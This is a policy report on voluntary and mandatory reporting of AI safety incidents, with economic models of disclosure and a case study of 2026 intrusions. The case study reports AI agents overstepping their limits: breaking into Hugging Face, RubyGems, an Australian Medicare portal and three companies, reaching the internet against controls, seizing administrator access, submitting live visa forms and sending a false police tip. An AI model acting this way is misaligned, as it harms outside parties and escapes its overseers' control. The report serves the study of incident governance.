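# Voluntary and mandatory reporting of AI safety failures: the critics' case and the evidence from other industries

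## What AI safety reporting is and who takes part

AI safety reporting means telling others about an artificial intelligence system's safety failures and near-failures. The person reporting might be a user whose chatbot gave dangerous advice, a researcher who found a way around a model's safeguards, or an employee of the company that built the model. The report might go to that company, a government office, rival companies or the public. Aviation and nuclear power have collected such reports about their own failures for decades, because engineers can only prevent a failure from recurring if they know about it.

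The AI field began safety reporting late. Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, in late 2018. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies were repeating the same mistakes at the time because nobody had built a shared record of what had gone wrong. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections, but eight years later that has mostly not happened.

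Much of the current argument is about frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is also about agents, AI models that take actions on computers by themselves over many steps. An agent can do damage without a person acting on its output, and sometimes without anyone noticing.

### Flaws, hazards, near misses and incidents

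If a law firm's research chatbot sometimes invents court cases when lawyers ask for precedents, it has a flaw, which is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. If the firm also lets its lawyers paste the chatbot's answers into court papers unchecked, that practice is a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

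An incident is a real event in which a system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If a colleague happens to check a case cited in a brief the night before it is due and finds that the case does not exist, the firm has had a near miss. Had the brief gone to the judge, the result would have been an incident. Many lawyers have submitted such briefs. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) includes among its entries for May to July 2026 *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, in which a lawyer received sanctions over citation errors from ChatGPT.

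The wording for flaw, hazard and incident follows *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which treats "flaw" as the broadest of these terms. Security specialists often say "vulnerability" where safety engineers say "hazard".

Near misses are harder to identify than the law firm suggests. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An example is a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, because the safeguard worked as designed. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on is usually a product error, which the editors call an "issue".

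Other sources define these terms differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an incident only if harm actually occurred. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an event that could plausibly have led to harm as an "AI hazard", which would include the law firm's near miss.

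US federal agencies have taken a different approach for agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the country's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An event can qualify without harming an outsider. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the event does not qualify, because someone did instruct it.

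Whether an event counts as an AI incident can depend on the definition used, as a case from 2026 shows. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live site and submitted the real form. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August and processed none of them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, considers this very similar to the control incident that the agencies describe. It is hard to fit under the OECD's definition, which requires injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damage to property, communities or the environment. The laws of the European Union, California and New York use even narrower terms, tied mostly to death, injury and other serious harm.

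Near misses are worth collecting even though they caused no harm. Hoefer points out that they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. High-risk industries collect them routinely. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Four flows of information

"Reporting" covers four quite different flows of information, and a company can be generous with one and miserly with another.

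Outsiders report flaws to developers, users through report forms and security researchers often through bug bounties, in which a company pays people for the flaws they find. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report nothing, partly because they lack legal protection, and that others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The forms differ widely in what they accept and ask for.

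A developer can report an event to a government, as Anthropic did with the visa applications. Legislators in the EU and some US states have begun to require such reports, but at the US federal level they are still largely voluntary. The government that receives a report may also be the victim of the event, as the State Department nearly was. Warning an affected party so that it can check its systems is different from reporting to a regulator, and the federal guidance lists the two separately.

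Developers can also report flaws to one another, and they have reason to, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on several. An informal exchange between safety teams could fix the weakness within days. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass the flaw reports they receive to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly share the weakness, so the outsider who found the flaw has to write to each company in turn.

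Finally, a developer tells the public, usually in a safety report on its own website. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI published a technical report and let an outside organisation investigate. Publication also reaches rivals and governments, which makes it the most useful flow when it works. But the developer chooses when to publish and what to include. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

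### Voluntary, mandatory and hybrid regimes

Here, a reporting regime is voluntary if no law requires the reports, even if companies have promised or been encouraged to make them. In October 2026, a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. But Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out, so reporting a breakout to the federal government is still voluntary in this sense.

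A mandatory regime requires reports by law and sets a penalty for failing to make them. A hybrid regime combines a legal duty to report some events with a protected voluntary channel for others. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a hybrid regime in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), arguing that mandatory and voluntary reporting each have gaps when used alone. Its proposal would add a third channel for the public, journalists and watchdog groups, who see harms that regulators and developers may not hear about.

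Any legal duty to report needs a reporting threshold, the test an event must meet before it has to be reported. A high threshold reduces paperwork but leaves most near misses unrecorded, while a low one can produce more reports than the receiving office can read.

It also needs a reporting deadline, the time allowed between learning of an event and reporting it. Because that time starts only when the event is discovered, a deadline does not address slow detection. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. As Hoefer recounts, Anthropic detected this in late September and the police department heard of it in early October. Under a 15-day deadline, California's usual limit for the events its law covers, the clock would have started in late September, and Anthropic could have met the deadline even though the police had gone uninformed for about two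 months.

Safe harbour is a promise that someone who reports in good faith will not be punished or sued for what the report reveals. Longpre and Appel want this protection for outside researchers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a think tank on AI governance, proposes trying it for developers too. A candid account of what failed, and of what the engineers knew at the time, is useful both to people trying to prevent the next failure and to lawyers suing the developer.

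### What the public databases collect

Most published statistics on AI incidents come from two collections, and neither depends mainly on developers' reports.

Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes in *TIME* as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. The database's editors review submissions and record publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm, without ruling on whether each allegation is true. News articles about the same event share one entry. By the end of July 2026, entry numbers had reached 1,618.

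Anyone can submit an incident to the database, but four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents it held in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). The most common sources were American and British news outlets, with *The Guardian* first. Submitters had no duty to report and no reward for doing so. The figures are more than two years old, but the database still relies on volunteers and the press.

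The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and everything else. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, about twelve times the AI Incident Database's July total. The OECD acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards, and it is developing a way for people to submit cases directly.

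Reliance on the press affects which incidents are recorded. Of the 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, Atherton grouped 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence operations, and 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Scams have victims who talk to reporters. Incidents in which a model evades its controls on a company's own servers lack such witnesses, so they will rarely appear in either collection unless the company or someone affected discloses them.

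### The measurement problem

Under-reporting is the share of reportable events that never reach the body meant to receive them. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports in a year. Under-reporting is 20% if 50 reportable events took place, and 99% if 4,000 did. The regulator cannot work out the rate from the reports alone, because it does not know how many events took place.

Trends in the number of reports can be as misleading as totals. If 400 events happen in one year and companies report 10% of them, there are 40 reports. If events fall to 200 the next year but companies report 40% of them, there are 80 reports, twice as many even though events have halved. Similarly, a developer that watches its models closely may look worse than a careless rival because it finds more to report.

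Public databases show how hard it is to count AI incidents. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025, while the OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The gap reflects different definitions and collection methods, and it doesn't show how many events both databases missed. Counts within a single database also depend on which sources are searched. A cluster of entries from Kosovo appeared in mid-2026 because of a decision to work back through the local press there by Atherton, who warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur.

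A count of events by someone other than the people who decide whether to report them would help. An inspector could read a random sample of a company's logs or compare its reports with complaints from those affected. The check has to catch both events the company may have kept quiet about and events it may never have noticed. There could be many unnoticed events. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

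AI developers have once done something close to a recount of their safety failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test that went wrong. Developers then looked for similar cases and quickly found them at other firms. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed these cases. The search proves that the earlier record was incomplete, but it cannot provide a rate of under-reporting because nobody knows how many cases it missed.

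### The dispute

Critics argue that voluntary reporting misses the most important incidents because a company loses little by staying silent, the benefits of a report go largely to others, and disclosures lag behind the technology. GovAI also argues that current laws do not reliably get incidents reported or investigated. GovAI notes that the public learned of the 2026 cases from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI firms, the breached companies and government testers.

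Defenders of voluntary reporting reply that organizations have disclosed failures without being required to. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) notes that the testing firm Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI both published accounts of agents attacking Epoch's website, though no regulator had asked them to. Neely also argues that law usually codifies safety practices that markets have already built. McGregor, who wants far more reporting than exists today, warns from the experience of aviation that people report failures when they trust that the system exists to prevent future ones, and that fear of punishment destroys this trust.

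## Why a company might stay silent: the critics' argument

Unless a victim or an employee speaks up first, outsiders learn of a safety failure inside an AI company only if the company looks for failures, notices this one, decides to report it and does so in time to help. Some are lost at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 reportable events happen at a company in a year. The company keeps usable records of 80, and its staff recognise 40 of those as failures. They report 20, 10 of them in time to protect anyone. A law that made the company report every failure its staff recognised would double the timely reports to 20, assuming half still came late, but it would not reveal the 60 events that its staff never recognised as failures.

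Most critics of voluntary reporting object that it lets the company decide whether to disclose. Carson (2026), who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* that reporting should be "mandatory, not voluntary" and that the public's knowledge of a serious AI cyberattack "should not depend on a company choosing to disclose". JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Common Dreams that "the only protections the US has in place are completely voluntary", which is close to true at the federal level but leaves out the state laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the state laws after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and still concluded that "most incidents will go unreported".

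### The decision to tell

A company that considers only its own interest will report an event if

*b* + *pF* > *c*

Here *b* is what the company itself gains by reporting, such as customers' trust or outside help with a fix, and *c* is what it loses through lawsuits, bad press and whatever rivals learn from the report. If the company stays silent, the event may still come out, with probability *p*, and the company then loses *F*, which covers the damage from the news and the extra penalty for having hidden it. The company expects to gain *b* − *c* by reporting and to lose *pF* by staying silent, so it does better by reporting when *b* − *c* is greater than −*pF*.

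Some invented numbers show how the parts interact:

| Situation | *b* | *c* | *p* | *F* | *b* + *pF* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 5 | Silence |
| Large penalty | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 13 | Report |
| Large penalty, weak detection | 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 60 | 4 | Silence |

A penalty for silence works only if the company might be caught. When the chance of discovery is one in five, tripling the penalty leads the company to report. If the chance falls to one in twenty, the company is again better off staying silent unless the penalty exceeds 180.

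Detection seems weak in AI. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first to use their own best models, and to run them internally with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the break-in and announced it five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, no outside victim could have forced the company to disclose the incident.

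Two of Carson's proposals would raise *p*. Developers would have to preserve the logs of an incident, and independent auditors would have guaranteed, continuing access. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but Carson points out that OpenAI decided whether they could investigate, when, and how much they could examine.

Reporting may also burden honest companies more than it needs to. Arnold and Llerena argue that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than companies that cooperate less. Journalists and legislators can only ask about events they have heard of. Arnold and Llerena would reduce this burden, *c*, by protecting trade secrets, letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and allowing more time when no urgent response is needed.

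The rule is crude. It treats a company as a single decision-maker, although the engineer who finds a failure and the lawyer who reads the draft report may want different things. *b* is also easy to underestimate, because a company that sells itself on safety may gain a good deal from being candid, and some firms have disclosed failures without being asked. A very large *F* can also push companies into reporting everything to be safe, as banks have done with suspicious transactions. But if the rule is roughly right, companies should report more where outsiders can discover what they hid, and heavier fines alone should change little where outsiders can't.

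### Who gains from a report

The benefit in the decision rule is only the reporting company's own. Suppose a report costs the company 10 and saves 4 for each of five developers, including the company itself. The group saves 20, twice the report's cost, but the company saves only 4, so it loses 6 by reporting.

Suppose each of the five developers finds one such flaw. If all of them report, each gains 20 and loses 10, for a net gain of 10. A developer that keeps quiet while the other four report gains 16 and loses nothing. Reporting always leaves the developer that does it 6 worse off, so each does better by keeping quiet whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, they all end up with nothing. Benefiting from others' reports without sharing one's own is called free-riding.

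Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that free-riding can stop companies from sharing security information even when sharing has no direct cost. In their mathematical model, two firms spend money to prevent break-ins, and when one shares what it knows, part of its spending protects the other too. Both firms' total costs fall if an outside body enforces a given level of sharing, but they share nothing if they can choose how much to share.

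In the simplest version of the model, a firm gains as much security from spending its partner shares as from its own. Suppose each firm would spend 10 if it were alone, and both now share half of what they know. Each can reach its old level of security by spending about 6.7. If one firm stops sharing, its partner has to go back to spending 10. The partner still shares half of that, so the firm that stopped can cut its own spending to 5. A firm loses by sharing its own knowledge because this lets its partner spend less, and the partner then has less to share in return.

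A firm may win customers when its rival has a break-in, which gives AI developers a further reason to keep quiet. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left this effect out of their model. But in the model, more sharing does not always mean more safety. In one example, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own spending so far that its chance of a break-in rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, even though its total costs fall.

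Their proposed remedy is to charge each member of a sharing organisation for the losses the other members suffer, minus a fixed refund. Each firm would then care about the others' break-ins as much as its own. Somebody would have to measure the losses and work out how large they would be if everyone behaved ideally, which would be very hard for AI incidents. The voluntary sharing centres the US government was promoting in 2003 had no incentives for full reporting.

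The AI Incident Database doesn't reward people for submitting reports either, and Agarwal and Nene found that the same is true of AIAAIC, another large collection. They expected this to cause under-reporting, and thought fear of exposing private data might also discourage people.

If free-riding is an important cause of silence, we should expect members of voluntary sharing schemes to take more information than they give, and to share more when a scheme gives information only to members who contribute.

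### What a delay costs

A company that intends to report may still wait until it has fixed the problem, finished its investigation or launched a product. Waiting does little harm to the company but can seriously harm others. Suppose four other developers have the same flaw in their models, and each has an average of 0.1 incidents a week because of it. Over eight weeks of silence, the expected number of repeat incidents is 4 × 0.1 × 8 = 3.2. If the company had warned the others after one week, it would have been 0.4.

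This assumes that a warning ends the danger at once. If the other developers need two weeks to fix the flaw, the totals become 4.0 and 1.2, but the seven weeks of extra delay still cause 2.8 incidents, all of them at the other developers.

Delay also makes a report less useful to governments and the public, because a report that arrives months late may describe a model that the company has already replaced with a more capable one. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between developers' internal models and their public ones to widen as companies use AI to speed up their own research.

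Reporting quickly can delay repairs, because the engineers who can explain what went wrong are often the ones trying to stop it. In those cases, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a brief notice first and a full account once the event is over.

If the critics are right about speed, other companies are likely to suffer the same failure while the first one stays silent. Developers did find similar cases after the Hugging Face break-in, which fits the argument but does not prove that an earlier warning would have prevented any of them.

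### Why silence might give a company away

Economists have a strong reply to the critics, which is that a company can't gain by staying silent if everyone knows what its silence means. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of boxes that can hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can either print the number on the label or leave the label blank. The seller can't gain by lying, because buyers can count the apples later and hold the seller to the label.

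The same reasoning applies to safety records instead of apples. Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and at first no company publishes its score. Customers assume that each company is average and pay for a score of 50, so every company above 50 can do better by publishing. Once those companies publish, customers know that the silent ones score between 0 and 50 and value them at 25. Companies between 25 and 50 now have a reason to publish too. Customers' estimate of the remaining silent companies falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

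Because people read silence as bad news, everyone but the worst discloses even when no law requires it. Economists call this unravelling. Paul Milgrom published the same result in 1981.

Vague claims don't help the seller either. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The result doesn't depend on competition. Grossman proves it for a single seller with no repeat customers, who has the strongest temptation to mislead.

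If AI safety worked this way, developers with good records would publish them, and customers and investors would assume the worst of the rest. Reporting laws would be redundant because they would reveal few failures that people hadn't already heard about or inferred.

### Where the unravelling stops

The argument depends on claims that a third party can check, such as a label stating how many apples are in a box. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which a patient can't easily verify. A developer's claim that it had no serious incidents last year is more like the doctor's, because outsiders would need the developer's logs to check it. If the companies with the best safety records can't prove how good those records are, the unravelling may never start.

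Disclosure also has costs. Suppose that publishing a score costs a company 10, in the same units as the scores. The unravelling then stops at 20. Customers value each silent company at 10, the average for scores between 0 and 20, so a company with a score of 20 gains nothing by paying 10 to distinguish itself. If publishing costs 25, every company below 50 stays silent. In practice, a company with a worse record has more to fear from lawsuits and bad press, so the cost is likely to be highest for the companies whose disclosure matters most.

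Another obstacle is that the audience may not know whether there is anything to disclose. Releasing some information, such as an earnings forecast, would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers withhold such information because investors can't be sure the managers have it. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, modelled both this doubt and the cost of disclosure, and in each case managers disclosed only news that was good enough.

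This kind of uncertainty can let many companies conceal poor safety records. Suppose that half of all companies have never measured their safety records. Customers can't distinguish them from companies that measured their records and disliked the result, so they value all silent companies alike. The unravelling then stops at a score of about 41. Companies that know they are below 41 stay silent, and customers value them at 41 even though their true average is about 21. If only one company in ten has never measured its record, the unravelling still stops at 24.

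This seems to describe AI in 2026 well. Until developers searched for break-ins like OpenAI's, customers could not know whether a silent developer was hiding a break-in, had missed one or had never had one.

Unravelling also fails if people trust silence too much. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when they were told nothing. Senders seem to have understood this, since their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs.

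The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. The public is in a similar position with AI companies, because it rarely finds out what a silent company was hiding. If customers kept valuing silence at 40 in the example above, every company below 40 could profit indefinitely by staying silent. However, large investors and specialist journalists may well be harder to fool than players in a laboratory.

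The critics' complaint about scrutiny is even harder to reconcile with the theory. In Grossman's market, a company is worse off if it stays silent, but if Arnold and Llerena are right, AI companies are worse off when they disclose, because disclosure brings scrutiny.

If unravelling works, companies should disclose bad news with or without a law. If it stops early, they should publish their good news and smaller failures, while serious failures should come out mostly through victims and investigators. In that case, a new mandate should also produce a jump in reported bad news.

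### How a duty to tell can discourage looking

The main theoretical objection to mandates is that they give companies a reason not to look for failures, because a law can only make a company disclose what it knows. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out when this might make a mandate worse than no mandate.

The model assumes that each company sells a product without knowing how harmful it is, and can pay to find out. Investigating costs some companies more than others. A mandate requires a company that investigates to publish the result, while voluntary disclosure lets it publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Customers understand this and think less of silent companies, but they don't assume the worst, since some of those companies never investigated.

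A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a mandate can remove the incentive to investigate. Suppose every company has an even chance of scoring 100 or 0 for safety, and customers pay a price equal to the score they expect. Under a mandate, a company that investigates gets 100 or 0, which averages 50. A company that doesn't investigate also gets 50, so it has no reason to spend anything on finding out.

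If the mandate is removed and a third of companies investigate, customers value a silent company at 40, given how many silent companies are hiding a bad result. A company that investigates can keep a bad result to itself, so it gets 100 if the result is good and 40 if it is bad, an average of 70. A company that doesn't investigate gets 40, so investigating is now worth 30.

In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, investigating has some value even under a mandate, because a company can adjust its price to what it learns. But investigating is always worth more under voluntary disclosure, because a company can withhold a bad result, and a company that hasn't investigated suffers from the suspicion that it is withholding one.

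Polinsky and Shavell find that a mandate can do either more good than harm or more harm than good. For any given amount of knowledge, a mandate is better, because customers learn the bad news along with the good. It also frees companies that haven't investigated from undeserved suspicion. But fewer companies investigate under a mandate, so some good news is never discovered. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

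The result also depends on who pays for the harm. If courts hold companies liable only for carelessness, the result is the same, because companies in the model take enough care to avoid liability and customers still bear the harm. If companies must pay for all harm however careful they were, customers expect full compensation and stop worrying about the risk, so a mandate makes no difference. If customers can take precautions, a company that pays for all harm has a reason to publish even bad news, so that customers protect themselves.

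AI differs from the model in two ways that weaken the case for voluntary disclosure and one that strengthens it. First, companies gather more knowledge under voluntary disclosure but share it only when it is favourable, whereas incident reporting is meant mostly to collect bad news. Second, the model relies on customers to punish a product that might harm them, but AI failures can hurt outsiders such as Hugging Face. Third, companies in the model choose their level of care before they learn about the harm, whereas a real developer that finds a flaw can fix it without telling anyone. If a mandate stops the developer from looking, the flaw stays, so the objection to mandates is stronger than the model suggests.

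Arnold and Llerena, who are critics of voluntary reporting, warn that if a duty to report applies only to what a company finds in its risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has an incentive to do them badly or skip them. They therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find.

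Real governments know too little to set perfect test requirements. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A regulator writing test requirements for AI would have even more trouble identifying the important dangers in advance.

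If the effect is strong, a new reporting duty would probably lead companies to test less, monitor less or keep fewer records, and the number of reports could stay low while failures continue. If it is weak, companies would probably keep testing about as much as before and report more of what they find. Laws that require testing as well as reporting would probably reduce the problem, at least for the dangers the required tests cover.

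## The 2026 AI agent intrusions and how they came to light

In 2026, AI agents from several frontier developers entered computer systems without permission, mostly during training or testing. No US federal law clearly required the developers to report these intrusions, so the cases are a fair test of what developers disclose when the choice is largely theirs.

The table shows the dates for each case and who spoke publicly first. A dash marks a missing date, which does not mean the company kept it secret.

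| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Affected party heard from developer | Public heard | First to speak publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at RubyGems | 5 May to 18 June | Unclear | Reportedly not before September | 12 May (attack), 11 September (OpenAI's role) | RubyGems, then outside researchers |
| OpenAI at Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
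| OpenAI at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| Google at three companies | May | Probably late July | – | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Meta at another company | – | – | – | August | – |
| Anthropic at outside systems during tests | – | – | – | 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's visa applications | May and August | – | – | – | – |
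| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | – | – |

### How the cases came out

RubyGems is a service where programmers download packages, which are bundles of shared code for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents uploaded their first package there on 5 May and submitted more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems announced that it was under attack and closed registration to new users for four days, but it could not tell who was responsible. Security companies could not work out the attack's purpose, because the agents were collecting meeting calendars and agendas that British local councils had already made public.

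Four months later, on 11 September, the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) lists the main clues. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as their author. In June the agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as agents that took over a German wiki in May. Mostly the same researchers had uncovered the wiki case a week earlier, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own.

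The researchers called the RubyGems evidence circumstantial, but OpenAI confirmed its role almost immediately. It said its agents had used the platform to reach the internet for "benign tasks" (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, 2026). The researchers also found attempts to steal users' access keys. Willison notes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) that it isn't clear whether any succeeded.

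So the chance of discovery, *p* in the decision rule, was above zero but depended partly on luck. If the agents had given their packages blander names, the researchers would have had much less evidence to work from.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, got in touch, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity on the company's internal systems on 19 July. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI told the public the next day.

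The Australian case took longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

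On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the email until their daily check the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly.

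Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It acknowledged that it should have notified the government promptly after finding the breaches (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in Sydney (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*).

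Google's case reached the public through the press. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, during a test run by an outside firm, Irregular. Google said the model treated the three websites as part of the test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). According to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026), Google confirmed the story after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it on 18 September, and the model reportedly took no information. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026) notes that Google also said it had informed the three organisations. The companies may therefore have known well before the public did.

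Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic itself revealed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case.

Two further Anthropic cases, the unfinished visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, involved no break-in. They are relevant here because outsiders would have had little reason to suspect an AI company, since a half-completed form or a bad tip has many likelier explanations.

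### Late detection and late telling

The public can hear about an incident late because the developer was slow to notice it or slow to disclose it. A duty to report shortens only the second delay.

In the Medicare case, 83 days passed by the Australian calendar between the break-in and OpenAI's email. OpenAI's security team had a written record of the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but the company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. If a law had required OpenAI to send a notice as soon as it had that record, Services Australia would still have heard almost eight weeks after the break-in.

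According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it waited the 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, but it admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The reason is believable but poor, because Services Australia did not need a full account to start closing the hole. The email that eventually came was five paragraphs long, and something that short could probably have been sent in August, with the details to follow.

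In the Hugging Face case, almost all of the delay was in detection. The break-in ended on 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day, so even a strict reporting deadline would have saved very little time. Most of the delay with the false police tip also came before Anthropic noticed it.

Google's delay seems to have been split more evenly between discovering the incident and disclosing it. Fischer and Presta found that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public, which implies that it knew by late July, about two months after the test. Other developers were looking for cases like OpenAI's at that time, so Google may have found out by searching old records, though that is an inference from the timing.

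RubyGems is the hardest case to classify. The researchers say OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its role in the attack before they published. Willison points out that OpenAI either had searched its records after the Hugging Face break-in and failed to find the RubyGems attack, or had found it and decided not to tell RubyGems. A reporting law could have helped only in the second case.

One detail in OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, suggests but does not prove the first possibility, a failure to notice. A timeline at the end dates the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform to 26 May, three weeks after the first RubyGems packages went up. Publishing a date it knew to be wrong would have been a foolish risk for OpenAI, especially when the packages were public. But the timeline covers events leading up to the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI may have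 meant something narrower.

Noticing an event also isn't the same as understanding it. OpenAI's own account of the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in includes several warnings that its staff saw:

- Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
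- On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and tightened access.
- On 7 July, the cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents were back on the public internet the next day.

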